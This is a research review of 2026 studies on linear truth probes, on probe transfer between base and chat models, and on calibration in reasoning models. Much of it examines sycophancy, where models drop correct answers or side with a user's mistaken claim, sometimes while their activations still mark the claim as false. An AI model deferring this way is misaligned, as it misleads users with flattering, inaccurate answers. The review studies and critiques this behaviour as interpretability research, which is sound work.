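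On the city statements, the same base probe scored 81.06% on the base model and 95.91% on the chat model, so the activations must differ. The chat model may separate true and false city statements more clearly, or tuning may have shifted all the scores so that zero became a better threshold. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations, but AUROC could. In Mistral, accuracy rose only from 93.78% to 95.82%.

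Scientific facts were the hardest set for nearly every probe, with accuracies of 77% to 82% in Llama and 75% to 76% in Mistral. The models' own probes did no better on average than the transferred ones, so transfer wasn't the problem. A direction taken from short, formulaic statements seems to work less well on a varied set.

Du and colleagues also ran the probe experiments on the Mistral SFT model but left it out of these results because its performance was no better than guessing. They don't make clear whether this refers to the probes or to the model's own true/false labels. Poor labelling is a doubtful explanation, because the same model labelled most kinds of statement well in another of their experiments. If the probes failed, tuning did not preserve a usable truth direction in this model, and omitting it makes the overall result look more consistent than it was.

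### How much a direction can turn

Du and colleagues found that the truth directions of the three Llama models had high cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. A probe trained on one model can still be useful on another even when their truth directions differ noticeably.

Tsatsos tested probes that detect harmful requests in four model families, comparing each base model with its successors, which were chat models and distilled reasoning models. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts turned by 17° to 35° between the base model and its successors. The base probe's AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 from base model to successor on the original test set, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a second one. In the distilled models, 38 directions built from labels unrelated to safety turned by amounts comparable to the harm direction.

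Tsatsos also found that the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of a set of harmless prompts written to sound harmful. The probes partly detect the appearance of harm, and a probe that does this can still transfer almost perfectly. A truth probe's successful transfer likewise doesn't show that it detects truth.

Another way to move a probe is to fit a map that translates one model's activations into another's. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026), probes for correctness on TruthfulQA transferred in both directions between base models and their chat versions when the map was fitted on data that included prompts from the task. Probes for the science test ARC transferred poorly into base models when the map was fitted on general data. Because a map can undo a rotation, successful transfer through a map is weaker evidence that tuning left the probe's direction in place than successful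 transfer of an unchanged probe.

### Pushing the chat model with the base model's direction

Du and colleagues then added the direction to the models' activations, or subtracted it, while the models labelled statements as true or false. Each prompt contained two true and two false examples with their labels, such as "The city of Kozhikode is in India. This statement is: TRUE". The prompt ended with a new statement and the words "This statement is:".

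They measured the effect with the average value of P = p(TRUE) − p(FALSE). For false statements pushed towards TRUE, it is

(P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

Suppose a model gives false statements a 5% chance of TRUE and a 95% chance of FALSE, so P is −0.90. If a push changes those chances to 90% and 10%, P becomes 0.80 and the effect is 1.70 / 1.90, or about 0.89. An effect of 1 means the model gives the wrong label a 100% chance, which is a slightly stricter standard than a full effect on Marks and Tegmark's scale.

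In the Llama chat model, effects across the six sets ranged from 0.62 to 0.88 for the model's own direction and from 0.66 to 0.90 for the base model's direction. Across all 18 comparisons in the two families, the effects of the two directions never differed by more than 0.04. Given the statement that Paris is in China, the chat model answered TRUE with a probability of 0.94 after a push along either direction.

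The base direction was at least as effective in 17 of the 18 comparisons, possibly because its vector was longer rather than because it is the better truth direction. The researchers added the whole difference of means without first scaling the two vectors to the same length.

Like a transferred probe, the test can also succeed when the direction has rotated somewhat. The researchers intervened at five successive layers in Llama, which may have been enough to change the label even with a somewhat misaligned direction. Near-equal effects show that the old direction still works, but they don't rule out a change in direction.

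The method can detect large changes, such as the one in the direction for refusing requests. The base model's direction had little similarity to the Llama chat model's, and it made the chat model refuse only 8% of harmless requests, compared with 100% for the chat model's own direction.

### Stored facts and the change in confidence

The same team compared where the models store facts, using a version of Marks and Tegmark's replacement experiment. At every layer and token, they replaced the activation from a false statement with its counterpart from a true one and recorded how much the model's preference for TRUE increased. The resulting map shows which positions affect that preference.

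The base and chat models' maps had a correlation of at least 0.98 on all seven datasets in both families. One dataset contained facts from the Tülu training data, so the result isn't limited to facts absent from the tuning data. But the correlation overstates the similarity, because the researchers set every value in the lower half of the range to zero before calculating it. It therefore mostly reflects agreement about a few influential positions (the subject, the object and the last token).

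Du and colleagues replaced activations in one model with those from another. Activations from a base model almost always worked in its tuned successor, raising the preference for TRUE as expected, but activations from the tuned model often failed in the base model. Du and colleagues conclude that tuned models can still use the old representations of facts but have also developed new ones. The paper plots these results without giving an overall success rate, so the size of the asymmetry is hard to judge. Still, the results are a useful warning that tuning can change how a model encodes a fact even when a fixed probe continues to work.

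They also examined whether "entropy neurons" caused the change in confidence. These units in the last layer have large weights but little direct effect on which token scores highest. They mainly change the scale of the scores, much as temperature does, so they are a plausible cause of overconfidence that adjusting the temperature can partly correct.

For each model, the researchers picked ten entropy neurons by their weights. The base and chat models shared eight of the ten in Llama 3.1 and nine in both Mistral and Llama 2, and the shared neurons had nearly identical weight statistics. Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence. The comparison supports only the narrower conclusion that tuning didn't replace these neurons or greatly change their output weights. Changes in earlier layers could still make a neuron with the same output weights more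 or less active after tuning. Measuring its activity on the same questions, or switching it off in both models, would test this.

### The statement's truth or the coming answer

Du and colleagues give two incompatible accounts of how they obtained the truth direction. In the main text, they say they put each statement after the four labelled examples and read the activation at the last token of the prompt. In the appendix, they say they gave the models each statement on its own, read the activation at the statement's last token, and used the labelled examples only for the interventions.

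If the main text is right, the probe reads the activation just before the model writes TRUE or FALSE. That activation probably contains information about which word comes next, and a difference of means would pick it up. Because the models label most simple statements correctly, "this statement is true" and "the next word is TRUE" are nearly the same label. A probe for the coming answer would therefore score well on all six sets, and it would probably transfer between the models because both choose from the same two words. The intervention would then be close to circular, because adding a signal for writing TRUE would make the model write TRUE.

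Two experiments could distinguish a probe that tracks truth from one that tracks the model's answer. The first would test the probe on statements that the model labels wrongly, where a truth probe should agree with the facts and an answer probe with the model. The second would change the format so that the model writes "yes" when a statement is false, which would reverse a direction for an affirmative answer but not a truth direction.

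The objection is much weaker if the appendix is right. A bare statement doesn't prompt the model to choose between TRUE and FALSE, so a direction found at the end of one can't depend on that choice. The interventions would also be more impressive, because a direction taken from plain statements would control the labels in a different kind of prompt. The appendix may describe what the researchers did more accurately, since it gives the exact layers and token positions, but that doesn't resolve the contradiction.

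Marks and Tegmark, and later studies, found directions that separate true from false statements even when the model is given only the statement and is not asked for a verdict. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) compared chat models reading statements with and without an instruction to judge their correctness. The instruction significantly changed the geometry of the probes and could improve their generalization to factual statements. If base and chat models receive different prompts, a difference between their truth directions may therefore come from the request to judge rather than from training.

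### Negation, arithmetic and common belief

Poulis and colleagues also trained probes at every layer, which helps show what a direction from layer 12 can and can't do. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, probes trained on affirmative city statements were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, they almost always ranked false negated city statements above true ones. The same probes worked on both kinds of statement only in the middle layers.

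The two-direction model from *Truth is Universal* describes this change. At layer 7, the direction that flips under negation accounted for about 0.38 of the truth-related variance, and the general truth direction for about 0.1. At layer 12, they accounted for about 0.33 each. With shares this similar, a probe trained only on affirmative statements would score close to chance on negated ones.

Du and colleagues took their Llama direction from layer 12 and did not test the transferred probes on negated statements, so their result may concern a direction that works only for affirmative statements. It would be easy to repeat the transfer in a later layer, or to train on both affirmative and negated statements.

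Poulis and colleagues found that probes became accurate only in later layers for arithmetic statements such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" and for statements that required counting how many cities in a list belonged to a country. Du and colleagues tested only recall, so their results don't show whether tuning also preserves a truth direction for answers the model has to compute.

The six test sets at least make it difficult to succeed through wording alone, because the sixth set mostly uses different words from the training data. In *How High Is 0.6?*, a classifier trained only on the words of "larger than" statements got every "smaller than" statement wrong. Truth probes did substantially better than such classifiers in two of the paper's transfer tests, but two others showed a different pattern.

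Common belief is a more serious problem, because the test sets contain no group of statements on which truth and popular opinion disagree. If the base model's direction represents what people commonly assert, and tuning leaves that feature unchanged, the transferred probe will score just as well as one that tracks truth. Comparing checkpoints can't separate the two when the direction barely changes. Plain statements are also an easy case, and in later experiments probes failed to transfer to answers that defer to a user.

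### From early pretraining to the finished model

In October 2026, Wu and Wei reported a much larger test of refitted truth probes in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. They used short statements from Wikidata, a public database of facts, arranged in pairs that differ only in the answer. In one pair, Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army in the true statement and in the United States Marine Corps in the false one. The false answer is always true of someone else, so a probe can't do well merely by recognizing answers that tend to be correct.

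The researchers trained a new linear probe for each checkpoint with up to a million labels, and tested it on 36,000 other examples. They measured error as 1 − AUROC, so random guessing scores 0.5. The table shows the results for two sizes of OLMo 3, using probes trained on a million labels. The early checkpoint is from after 10,000 training steps for the 7-billion-parameter model and 15,000 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

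| Checkpoint | OLMo 3 7B | OLMo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining | 0.286 | 0.177 |
| End of the first pretraining stage | 0.151 | 0.103 |
| Released base model | 0.111 | 0.072 |
| Final tuned model | 0.096 | 0.062 |

For both sizes, over 90% of the fall in error came before SFT. The smaller model's error was slightly lower at the end of the second pretraining stage (0.105) than in the released base model. Even so, most of what these probes detect comes from pretraining, and tuning makes it a little easier to detect.

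That last gain was already present after SFT. With a million labels, the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints had errors within 0.002 of each other. Preference tuning and later training neither removed the information nor made it noticeably more accessible, even though the final 32-billion-parameter model was the reasoning version, Think.

Tuning helped more when labels were scarce. With 1,000 labels, the smaller model's error was 0.21 for the base checkpoint and 0.14 to 0.16 for the tuned ones. The larger model's error fell from 0.15 to 0.10–0.11. Here DPO did seem to help the smaller model, reducing its error from 0.16 after SFT to 0.14, but it didn't help the larger one. A million labels removed most of the base models' disadvantage, so the base models probably contained much of the same information as the tuned ones, but in a form that a probe needed more examples to find.

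The prompt format could explain part of the difference. Wu and Wei presented every statement as a user's turn in a chat, using the same template for base and tuned models, but only the tuned models were trained extensively on such conversations. The probe also reads the last token of the prompt, where a chat model may already be representing whether its reply will agree with the user or correct them. Repeating the comparison on bare statements would show how much of the gain depends on the format.

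The gain also appears in models other than OLMo. Wu and Wei tested chat versions of Qwen2.5 at seven sizes, and with 100,000 labels the chat models' error was 0.60 to 0.87 times that of the base models. A tuned Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters had an error of 0.036, slightly worse than the expected 0.032, but the expected value came from the trend across other base models, not from the model's own base version.

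These probes can't show whether the truth direction stayed the same, because the researchers fitted a new probe each time. But the statements are better than the usual ones about cities for testing whether probes detect common belief. Few people have any opinion about which branch of the military Bruce Darnell served in, so the probes are unlikely to be detecting what most people think. They might still detect how strongly the training text connects a name with an answer. For a database fact that often appears in that text, a probe that detects this connection would give the same result as one that detects truth.

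### A fixed direction after new training

*Social Priors* applied a Qwen3-32B direction unchanged to fine-tuned copies of the model, which tests what happens when the training text changes. The released model had already been tuned, so this isn't a transfer from base to chat. The new training was also fairly light, using next-token prediction on synthetic documents with LoRA adapters and no preference stage.

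The direction still separated true from false statements about ordinary facts well, with a median AUROC of 0.96, but it was harder to use as a detector. At a threshold that classified 1% of false statements as true, it correctly classified a median of 50% of true statements. At a 5% false positive rate, the median rose to 76%.

The more revealing test used claims invented for the study. The researchers wrote four sets of documents about why people use AI assistants, each presenting a different main motive as an established finding: helping others, exploiting others, pursuing legitimate personal goals, or simply completing a task. They trained separate copies of the model on the four sets. The fixed direction then gave higher scores to the claims a copy was trained on than to the three competing accounts.

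The same happened with nine more specific facts from each set, so the result didn't depend on one repeated sentence. When the researchers negated the claims, the scores of a model's own claims fell and those of the competing claims rose in all 12 cases they could test. A probe that merely recognized familiar subjects shouldn't show these changes, because a claim and its negation concern the same subject.

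At most one of the four accounts of people's main motive can be right, and training on documents doesn't change why people use AI assistants, so in most of these models a false claim scored highest on the direction. This is strong evidence that the direction doesn't track truth independently of the training text. It could represent what the model has come to accept as true, even if it is false. It could also represent how probable a statement is, because the documents made their own claims more likely and the negations less likely. Training a model on documents that repeatedly quote a claim and then reject it would help separate these two explanations.

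## How base and chat models encode deference to a user, 2026

A base model's truth direction transfers well to chat models on short factual statements that nobody is pressing the model to accept. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (February 2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues tested truth probes on answers that a model had changed to match a user's belief, a behavior called sycophancy. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements did worse on these answers in chat models than in base models. Other groups tried that year to find out which training stage produces sycophancy and reached conflicting answers.

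### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues collected true and false statements of five kinds: definitions ("A triangle has three sides"), facts about the world, logical inferences, events in fiction (Frodo carrying the One Ring to Mordor) and ethics. For the first four kinds, they presented each statement to the model as an assistant's reply to "Please tell me a fact." Each ethical example was a description of an action followed by a judgment that it was wrong or not wrong.

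For the sycophancy set, a model first answered multiple-choice science and mathematics questions from MMLU, and its answers were treated as its own view. It then answered the same questions with an added short biography of an expert user who favored one option. Suppose the model had first chosen A. In the sycophantic example, the user favors D and the model answers D. In the matching honest example, the user favors A and the model answers A. The model agrees with the user in both, so a probe can't tell them apart by detecting agreement. It has to detect whether the answer is the one the model gave without pressure, or something correlated with that.

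The second set, called expectation-inverted, puts the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world" before Azaria and Mitchell's statements. The user has now asked for false statements, so the researchers count true ones as lies.

In the chat model Llama 3.3 70B, linear probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of data used to train them, and probes for the five kinds of truth transferred well to one another. These truth probes scored only about 0.55 on the two sets of lies. On the expectation-inverted set, a probe for literal truth would score close to 0 and a probe for doing what the user expects would score close to 1, so the truth probes don't seem to detect either one cleanly. A probe trained on the inverted set scored 0.28 on ordinary truth, equivalent to 0.72 with its labels reversed, so it had partly learned literal truth with the sign reversed.

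The comparison between base and chat models used probes trained on every kind of truth except ethical truth. On sycophantic answers, the probes scored 0.74 in both the 70- and 8-billion-parameter Llama base models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in their chat versions. A smaller Llama pair showed the same pattern. In two Qwen2.5 pairs, the gap appeared only with a much stronger penalty on large probe weights, so the result depends partly on how the probe is fitted. Even the base models' 0.74 is too low for a useful detector.

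### Whose answers the base models read

Ying and colleagues built the sycophancy set by questioning "the model" and sampling its answers. They don't say whether each base model generated its own answers or read those of its chat version, and the gap would mean something different in each case.

If the base models were given the chat models' answers, both versions processed the same text, but the selection of examples favors the base model. The set contains only questions on which the chat model deferred to the user. On those questions, the user's claim probably had an unusually strong effect on the chat model's activations, perhaps including the ones the truth probe uses. Because the questions were not selected for their effect on the base model, its probe could score higher even if tuning had not moved the truth direction. The label would also mark a departure from the chat model's view,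 which the base model may never have shared.

If each base model produced its own answers, the labels describe the right model, but the base and chat versions were tested on different questions. Llama 3.3 70B deferred to the user on only 8.5% of questions, more often when its confidence in its first answer was low. A base model might defer on more questions, or on easier ones.

An experiment would separate these effects if the base and chat models both answered the questions and each then read both sets of answers. Without that test, the result shows that a chat model's sycophantic answers look quite unlike ordinary falsehoods to a linear probe, but it is weaker evidence that post-training caused the difference.

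### Why a general direction can exist and steer badly

To explain which probes transfer, Ying and colleagues compared their directions with a cosine weighted by covariance. For two probes with weights a and b, it is

aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data. The weighting matters because activations vary a great deal in some dimensions and hardly at all in most others. Suppose there are two uncorrelated dimensions with variances of 100 and 0.01, and the probes' weights are (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is −0.8, which suggests nearly opposite directions. The weighted cosine is 99.91 / 100.09, or 0.998, because the dimension on which they disagree barely affects any score.

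Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine predicted how well a probe trained on one dataset would do on the other with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. A close fit is partly to be expected, because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of those probes was trained on that kind of data and separates it almost perfectly, so another probe with correlated scores will usually separate the data too. The measure is a good reason to distrust claims, based on a low ordinary cosine, that two truth directions are unrelated. It doesn't explain why tuning would change the correlation.

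A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one, including both kinds of lie. Ying and colleagues conclude that models contain truth directions at every level of generality, and that poor transfer between two datasets doesn't rule out a general one. To find the narrower directions, they fitted a probe on all the data, removed its direction from the activations, fitted another, and repeated this several times. After removing the shared directions, they could still train probes accurate on one dataset and close to chance on the rest.

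A direction that classifies every dataset correctly still may not be a single feature of the model. For example, one entry of the activation might separate true facts from false ones and be zero on the sycophancy set, while another separates honest answers from sycophantic ones and is zero on the facts. The sum of the two entries would classify both datasets correctly, even though they are unrelated features.

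The steering results are consistent with this. Ying and colleagues steered Llama 8B along various directions and measured the change in log p(correct answer) − log p(wrong answer) on 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one dataset raised it by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07 and the sycophancy direction lowered it further. They suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, and that only the specific directions affect what the model writes. All the effects are small. A change of 0.05 multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 1.05, and it mostly strengthened answers the model already favored.

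### Gap, push and flip

A probe's score on sycophantic answers doesn't show how easily a model defers to a user. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured this in October on 13 checkpoints from five lineages, in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They tested OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 after SFT, DPO and the final stage, the chat versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, and the base models. Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 share a base, and all the models have 7 or 8 billion parameters.

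The researchers put a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question and read the probabilities of the answer letters. They defined three quantities:

- **Gap:** log p(the model's own answer) − log p(the suggested answer). This is how firmly the model holds its answer against the suggestion.
- **Push:** the gap without the suggestion minus the gap with it.
- **Flip:** the suggested option becomes the model's most probable answer, which requires a push at least as large as the original gap.

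Most earlier studies of sycophancy reported only how often answers changed. In this two-option example, both models receive the same push, but only one changes its answer.

| | Own answer, before | Gap before | Push | Gap after | Own answer, after | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less firm model | 0.75 | 1.10 | 2 | −0.90 | 0.29 | Yes |
| Firmer model | 0.98 | 3.89 | 2 | 1.89 | 0.87 | No |

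Real tuned models behaved much like the case in the second row. Post-training made a model's lead for its first choice over its second two to twenty times larger, depending on the lineage and dataset, while accuracy on three of the four datasets changed by only a few points. The checkpoints with larger leads changed their answers less often than their base models, although suggestions shifted their preferences at least as much. A larger lead also makes a model less likely to give up a wrong answer when the user is right. According to Yao and colleagues, *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), which compares base and instruction-tuned models in six families, similarly found that tuning mainly increases the lead rather than reducing how far suggestions shift a model's preferences.

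Yao and colleagues then varied who made the claim and how strongly. They ranked the suggestions by how strongly each one pushed the model on average. They then checked whether each base model and the released models derived from it ranked ten pairs of suggestions in the same order, such as one from a professor and one from a stranger who is almost always wrong. The order matched in 196 of 200 cases. This suggests that deference to a claim in the prompt starts in pretraining.

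Base models defer only modestly to a professor or the user. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" endorses no answer, but it shifted these models toward B by between half and all of the amount that a professor's statement did. Compared with that neutral sentence, a statement from a professor or the user added about one log-odds unit, which multiplies the odds by 2.7, and a statement from an unreliable stranger added almost nothing. After tuning, the professor's and user's statements added two to four units in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but their effect stayed near the base level in the Llama lineage.

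### Giving way after answering

In a second test, the user responded to the model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," which gives no reason and names no alternative. The test worked on only three base models, because the OLMo 2 base model stopped replying with a letter. At every level of firmness, these three abandoned correct answers at most 20% of the time, except on the answers that Qwen2.5 held most loosely. Every tuned checkpoint abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did on equally firm answers. The released models did so more than half the time on loosely held answers, and between 6% and 52% of the time on their firmest fifth.

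The models already deferred to users after SFT. In the Tülu 3 lineage, the SFT checkpoint deferred most often and DPO reduced the rate, while in OLMo 2 the rate rose at every stage. Neither pattern fits the common explanation that preference tuning makes models sycophantic by rewarding agreement.

Naming an alternative had a much stronger effect. When "I think the answer is B" came as a reply to the model's answer, the tuned models switched answers on 61% to 100% of the questions they had got right, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. The tuned OLMo 2 checkpoints switched away from all of their most confident answers. Qwen2.5's chat model did so for only about a quarter of its most confident answers, so post-training doesn't necessarily make a model switch regardless of its confidence.

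The Llama 3.1 base model also switched on about half the questions when the user named an alternative, however firm its answer had been. The claim that base models keep their answers therefore applies mainly to objections that don't name an alternative. Copying could explain both results. After such an objection, the last answer in the conversation is the model's own, so a base model that tends to repeat the last answer would keep its own. When the user names an alternative, the model has a second answer it could repeat. Copying explains the Mistral base model's behavior less well, because that model rarely switched when its answer was firm.

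### Heads that respond to a false claim

A model that agrees with a mistaken user may have failed to detect the mistake, or it may have represented the mistake and agreed anyway. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, April 2026) argued for the second explanation using evidence from attention heads, the units that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one.

Pandey gave models trivia answers in two forms. In one, a user states a right or wrong answer and asks "Am I correct?", and in the other, the prompt asks whether a statement is true or false. For each form, Pandey ranked each model's attention heads by how much their output at the last token of the prompt differed between right and wrong answers. Across twelve models, a median of 67% of the top heads for one form were also top heads for the other. In Gemma 2 2B, the two forms shared 13 of their top 15 heads,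 compared with about one expected by chance.

The study calls the two forms sycophancy and lying, but it ranks heads for both by comparing false claims with true ones, regardless of whether the model deferred to the user or said anything false. The overlap shows that many of the same heads respond to an error whether a user asserts it or the prompt merely states it. The study also included prompts that told the model to lie, and the ranking from those prompts overlapped with the sycophancy ranking by between 25% and 74% in seven models.

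Switching off the 13 heads in Gemma 2 2B raised its agreement with mistaken users from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on true/false questions stayed at about 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference and not knowledge. But the steady accuracy shows only that the model can judge isolated statements without these heads. The effect on agreement also went the other way in Qwen3-8B, where switching off the shared heads lowered agreement with mistaken users by 61 points. That model's true/false accuracy was 50% before and after, no better than guessing.

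The stronger evidence comes from changing a model's tuning and checking what stays the same. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B has the same pretrained weights as Llama 3.1 70B but newer post-training. Its sycophancy rate was 3.5%, compared with 39% for Llama 3.1, but the two rankings still shared 51 of 72 heads, down from 57. Pandey also used DPO to train two chat models to correct mistaken users, and trained control copies on the same prompts with randomly assigned preferences. Pandey then tested whether a probe trained on users' right and wrong claims could separate true from false statements.

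| Model | Sycophancy, before → after DPO | Probe AUROC, before | After DPO | After random preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 28% → 2% | 0.844 | 0.836 | 0.843 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 52% → 28% | 0.674 | 0.648 | 0.676 |

Sycophancy dropped sharply, but the probe's AUROC stayed within the 0.05 margin Pandey had set in advance. The transfer here is between two tasks, so it doesn't show that the truth direction was unchanged. The training was also light, using LoRA adapters and 1,000 pairs of replies. Even so, a large change in deference required little change in how the model separated true claims from false ones.

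This seems to conflict with the low scores that Ying and colleagues reported for chat models. Pandey suggests that their probes overfitted because they used the full activations, but Pandey's own transfer probes were also logistic regressions on full activations. A more likely reason is that the two studies probed different tokens. Pandey used the end of the user's message, before the model replies, while Ying and colleagues averaged over the reply. A model could represent the user's claim as wrong while reading it and then process its own agreement much like any other answer.

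Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, also found a separation between truth and deference. In Gemma 3 4B, steering along a truthfulness direction made answers more accurate but didn't stop the model from abandoning correct answers when a user doubted them. Steering along a sycophancy direction made the model abandon them less often. The two directions had an average cosine of −0.22 within heads, but this was the ordinary cosine, which can be low even when probes agree.

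### Where the behavior begins

Some studies find that base models give way to the user in conversation. Yao and colleagues also cite Genadi's group as evidence that base models abandon answers about half the time, but they appear to have misread that paper. In its tables, "base" means the model without steering, and the replies are those of a chat model.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests at each stage of three model lineages. The table shows results from two of them, as percentages: how often a model dropped a correct mathematical or medical answer after a rebuttal, and how often it sided with a user's stated opinion, where 50% is neutral.

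| Test | Model | Base | SFT | Preference-tuned | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |

The base models gave way to rebuttals more than any of their successors. The Tülu base is the same Llama 3.1 model that rarely gave way to a bare objection in the tests by Yao and colleagues. The rebuttals here were stronger, and some included reasons and citations. When the user named an alternative in the tests by Yao and colleagues, that model gave way about half the time, which is close to the 59% here. The type of objection could therefore explain much of the difference between the two results. Some of the rest may be error,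 since other language models judged the replies and the base models' replies were often malformed.

Whether SFT appears to raise or lower sycophancy can depend on which earlier checkpoint it is compared with. SmolLM3's sycophancy rate fell from 65.9% to 24.5% during mid-training, a late phase of pretraining on selected data, and then rose to 53.4% after SFT. The rate after SFT is lower than the base model's but more than double the rate just before SFT.

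Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages to find where sycophancy originates. They wrote a moral verdict as the assistant's first answer, then measured how much more often the model changed it after the user disagreed than after the user made a neutral remark. In most lineages, models began giving way to the user before post-training. In OLMo 3 7B, the difference rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps when instruction-style data was introduced in mid-training, so a base model may already have learned some assistant behavior. In Apertus 8B, the difference stayed low until supervised fine-tuning. Because the researchers supplied the first verdict, the test doesn't show how a model treats an answer it reached itself.

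Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. They tested hints, wrongly labeled examples and invented earlier replies, and found that base models generally gave way to these cues much less than tuned models did, and that their activations encoded the cues more weakly. These findings agree with the results for bare objections but are hard to reconcile with base models' higher flip rate when a claim comes before the question.

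Evidence from activations is also inconclusive. Ying and colleagues attribute the separation between sycophancy and other falsehoods to post-training. Pandey found that the two tasks already shared 7 of their top 15 heads in a small Qwen base model, and argues that alignment training strengthens an existing structure. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took sycophancy directions from early OLMo 3 checkpoints and applied them to the finished chat model. Directions from five checkpoints between 210 billion and about 1 trillion training tokens all made the model's replies more sycophantic, but the effect was statistically significant for only two.

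Huang and Cai predicted which questions a released model would give way on, after accounting for how it answered without pressure. For six released models, knowing which questions the base model yielded on when given a stated opinion removed at most 15% of the remaining prediction error, while knowing this for the model's own DPO checkpoint removed 85% to 98%. Both sides could therefore be partly right, because a tendency to give way can begin in pretraining while later stages determine where it appears.

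Even a clear result for one training stage wouldn't fully explain what causes deference. In the lineages that Yang and colleagues studied, preference tuning raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and most of the final sycophancy was already present after SFT. But much of the SFT data came from other companies' models, which had themselves been preference-tuned. An SFT checkpoint may therefore have learned to defer by imitating models that human raters had rewarded for deferring.

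## Confidence in reasoning-trained models, 2025 to 2026

Researchers disagreed in 2025 about whether reasoning training improves calibration. In May, Yoon, Kim and colleagues reported in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* that reasoning-trained models state their confidence more accurately than ordinary chat models. In July, Damani, Puri and colleagues reported in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that ordinary RLVR, which rewards correct answers, harms calibration. They also cite Mei and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning models are overconfident and can become more so when they reason for longer. Much of the disagreement comes from what each group compared and how it measured confidence.

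### Stated confidence after long reasoning

Yoon's group tested six reasoning-trained models with about 32 billion parameters against chat models from the same four families. In the Qwen3 family, the two versions were the same model with written thinking switched on or off. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets. Two sets contained factual questions (TriviaQA and NonambigQA), and the other four were the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of two difficult multiple-choice tests. The prompt asked each model to answer, assess how sure it was, and choose one of ten confidence ranges. Some of the reasoning-trained models rarely assessed their own certainty, so the researchers inserted a sentence into their reasoning to prompt them to do so.

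In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning-trained model did better on every calibration measure. In the other three, all multiple-choice, the chat model had the higher AUROC. The table shows results for four pairs on TriviaQA, with the chat model first.

| Chat model → reasoning-trained model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.718 → 0.727 | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
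| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 0.814 → 0.824 | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 |
| EXAONE 3.5 → EXAONE Deep | 0.715 → 0.687 | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.749 → 0.763 |
| Qwen3, thinking off → on | 0.711 → 0.768 | 0.207 → 0.063 | 0.650 → 0.807 |

Accuracy changed little in the first three pairs, and EXAONE became better calibrated while getting less accurate, so higher accuracy can't explain the improvement in calibration. On NonambigQA, the reasoning-trained models were less overconfident than the chat models but still far from calibrated, with an ECE of 0.20 to 0.29 compared with 0.25 to 0.40.

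The Qwen3 comparison should be the most informative, because it tests the same model with thinking on and off. But the published results for Qwen3 with thinking on are identical to those for QwQ, another of the six models, in every column of both main tables. One set was probably copied by mistake.

Yoon and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning at eleven points, from beginning to end, and asked for an answer and a confidence level each time. The reasoning-trained models' calibration improved steadily on nearly every measure, while the chat models' showed no consistent improvement and sometimes got worse. To find out which parts of the reasoning mattered, they removed parts of what R1-Distill-Qwen had written and had it answer again, using GPT-4.1 for most of the editing. On TriviaQA, accuracy stayed between 72% and 73% after every edit, compared with 70% without any reasoning.

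| Reasoning the model was given | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the assessment of its confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without hedges such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and second thoughts | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 |

When alternatives and second thoughts were removed from the reasoning, ECE was about as high as with no reasoning at all. The researchers conclude that exploring alternatives lets a model correct its confidence as it goes. But the edited text also runs straight to one answer, which could explain the result if the model bases its stated confidence partly on the preceding text. Deleting the hedges also made the model overconfident, although it still ranked its answers well. Stated confidence may therefore depend on how the reasoning reads as well as on what the network has computed about the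 question.

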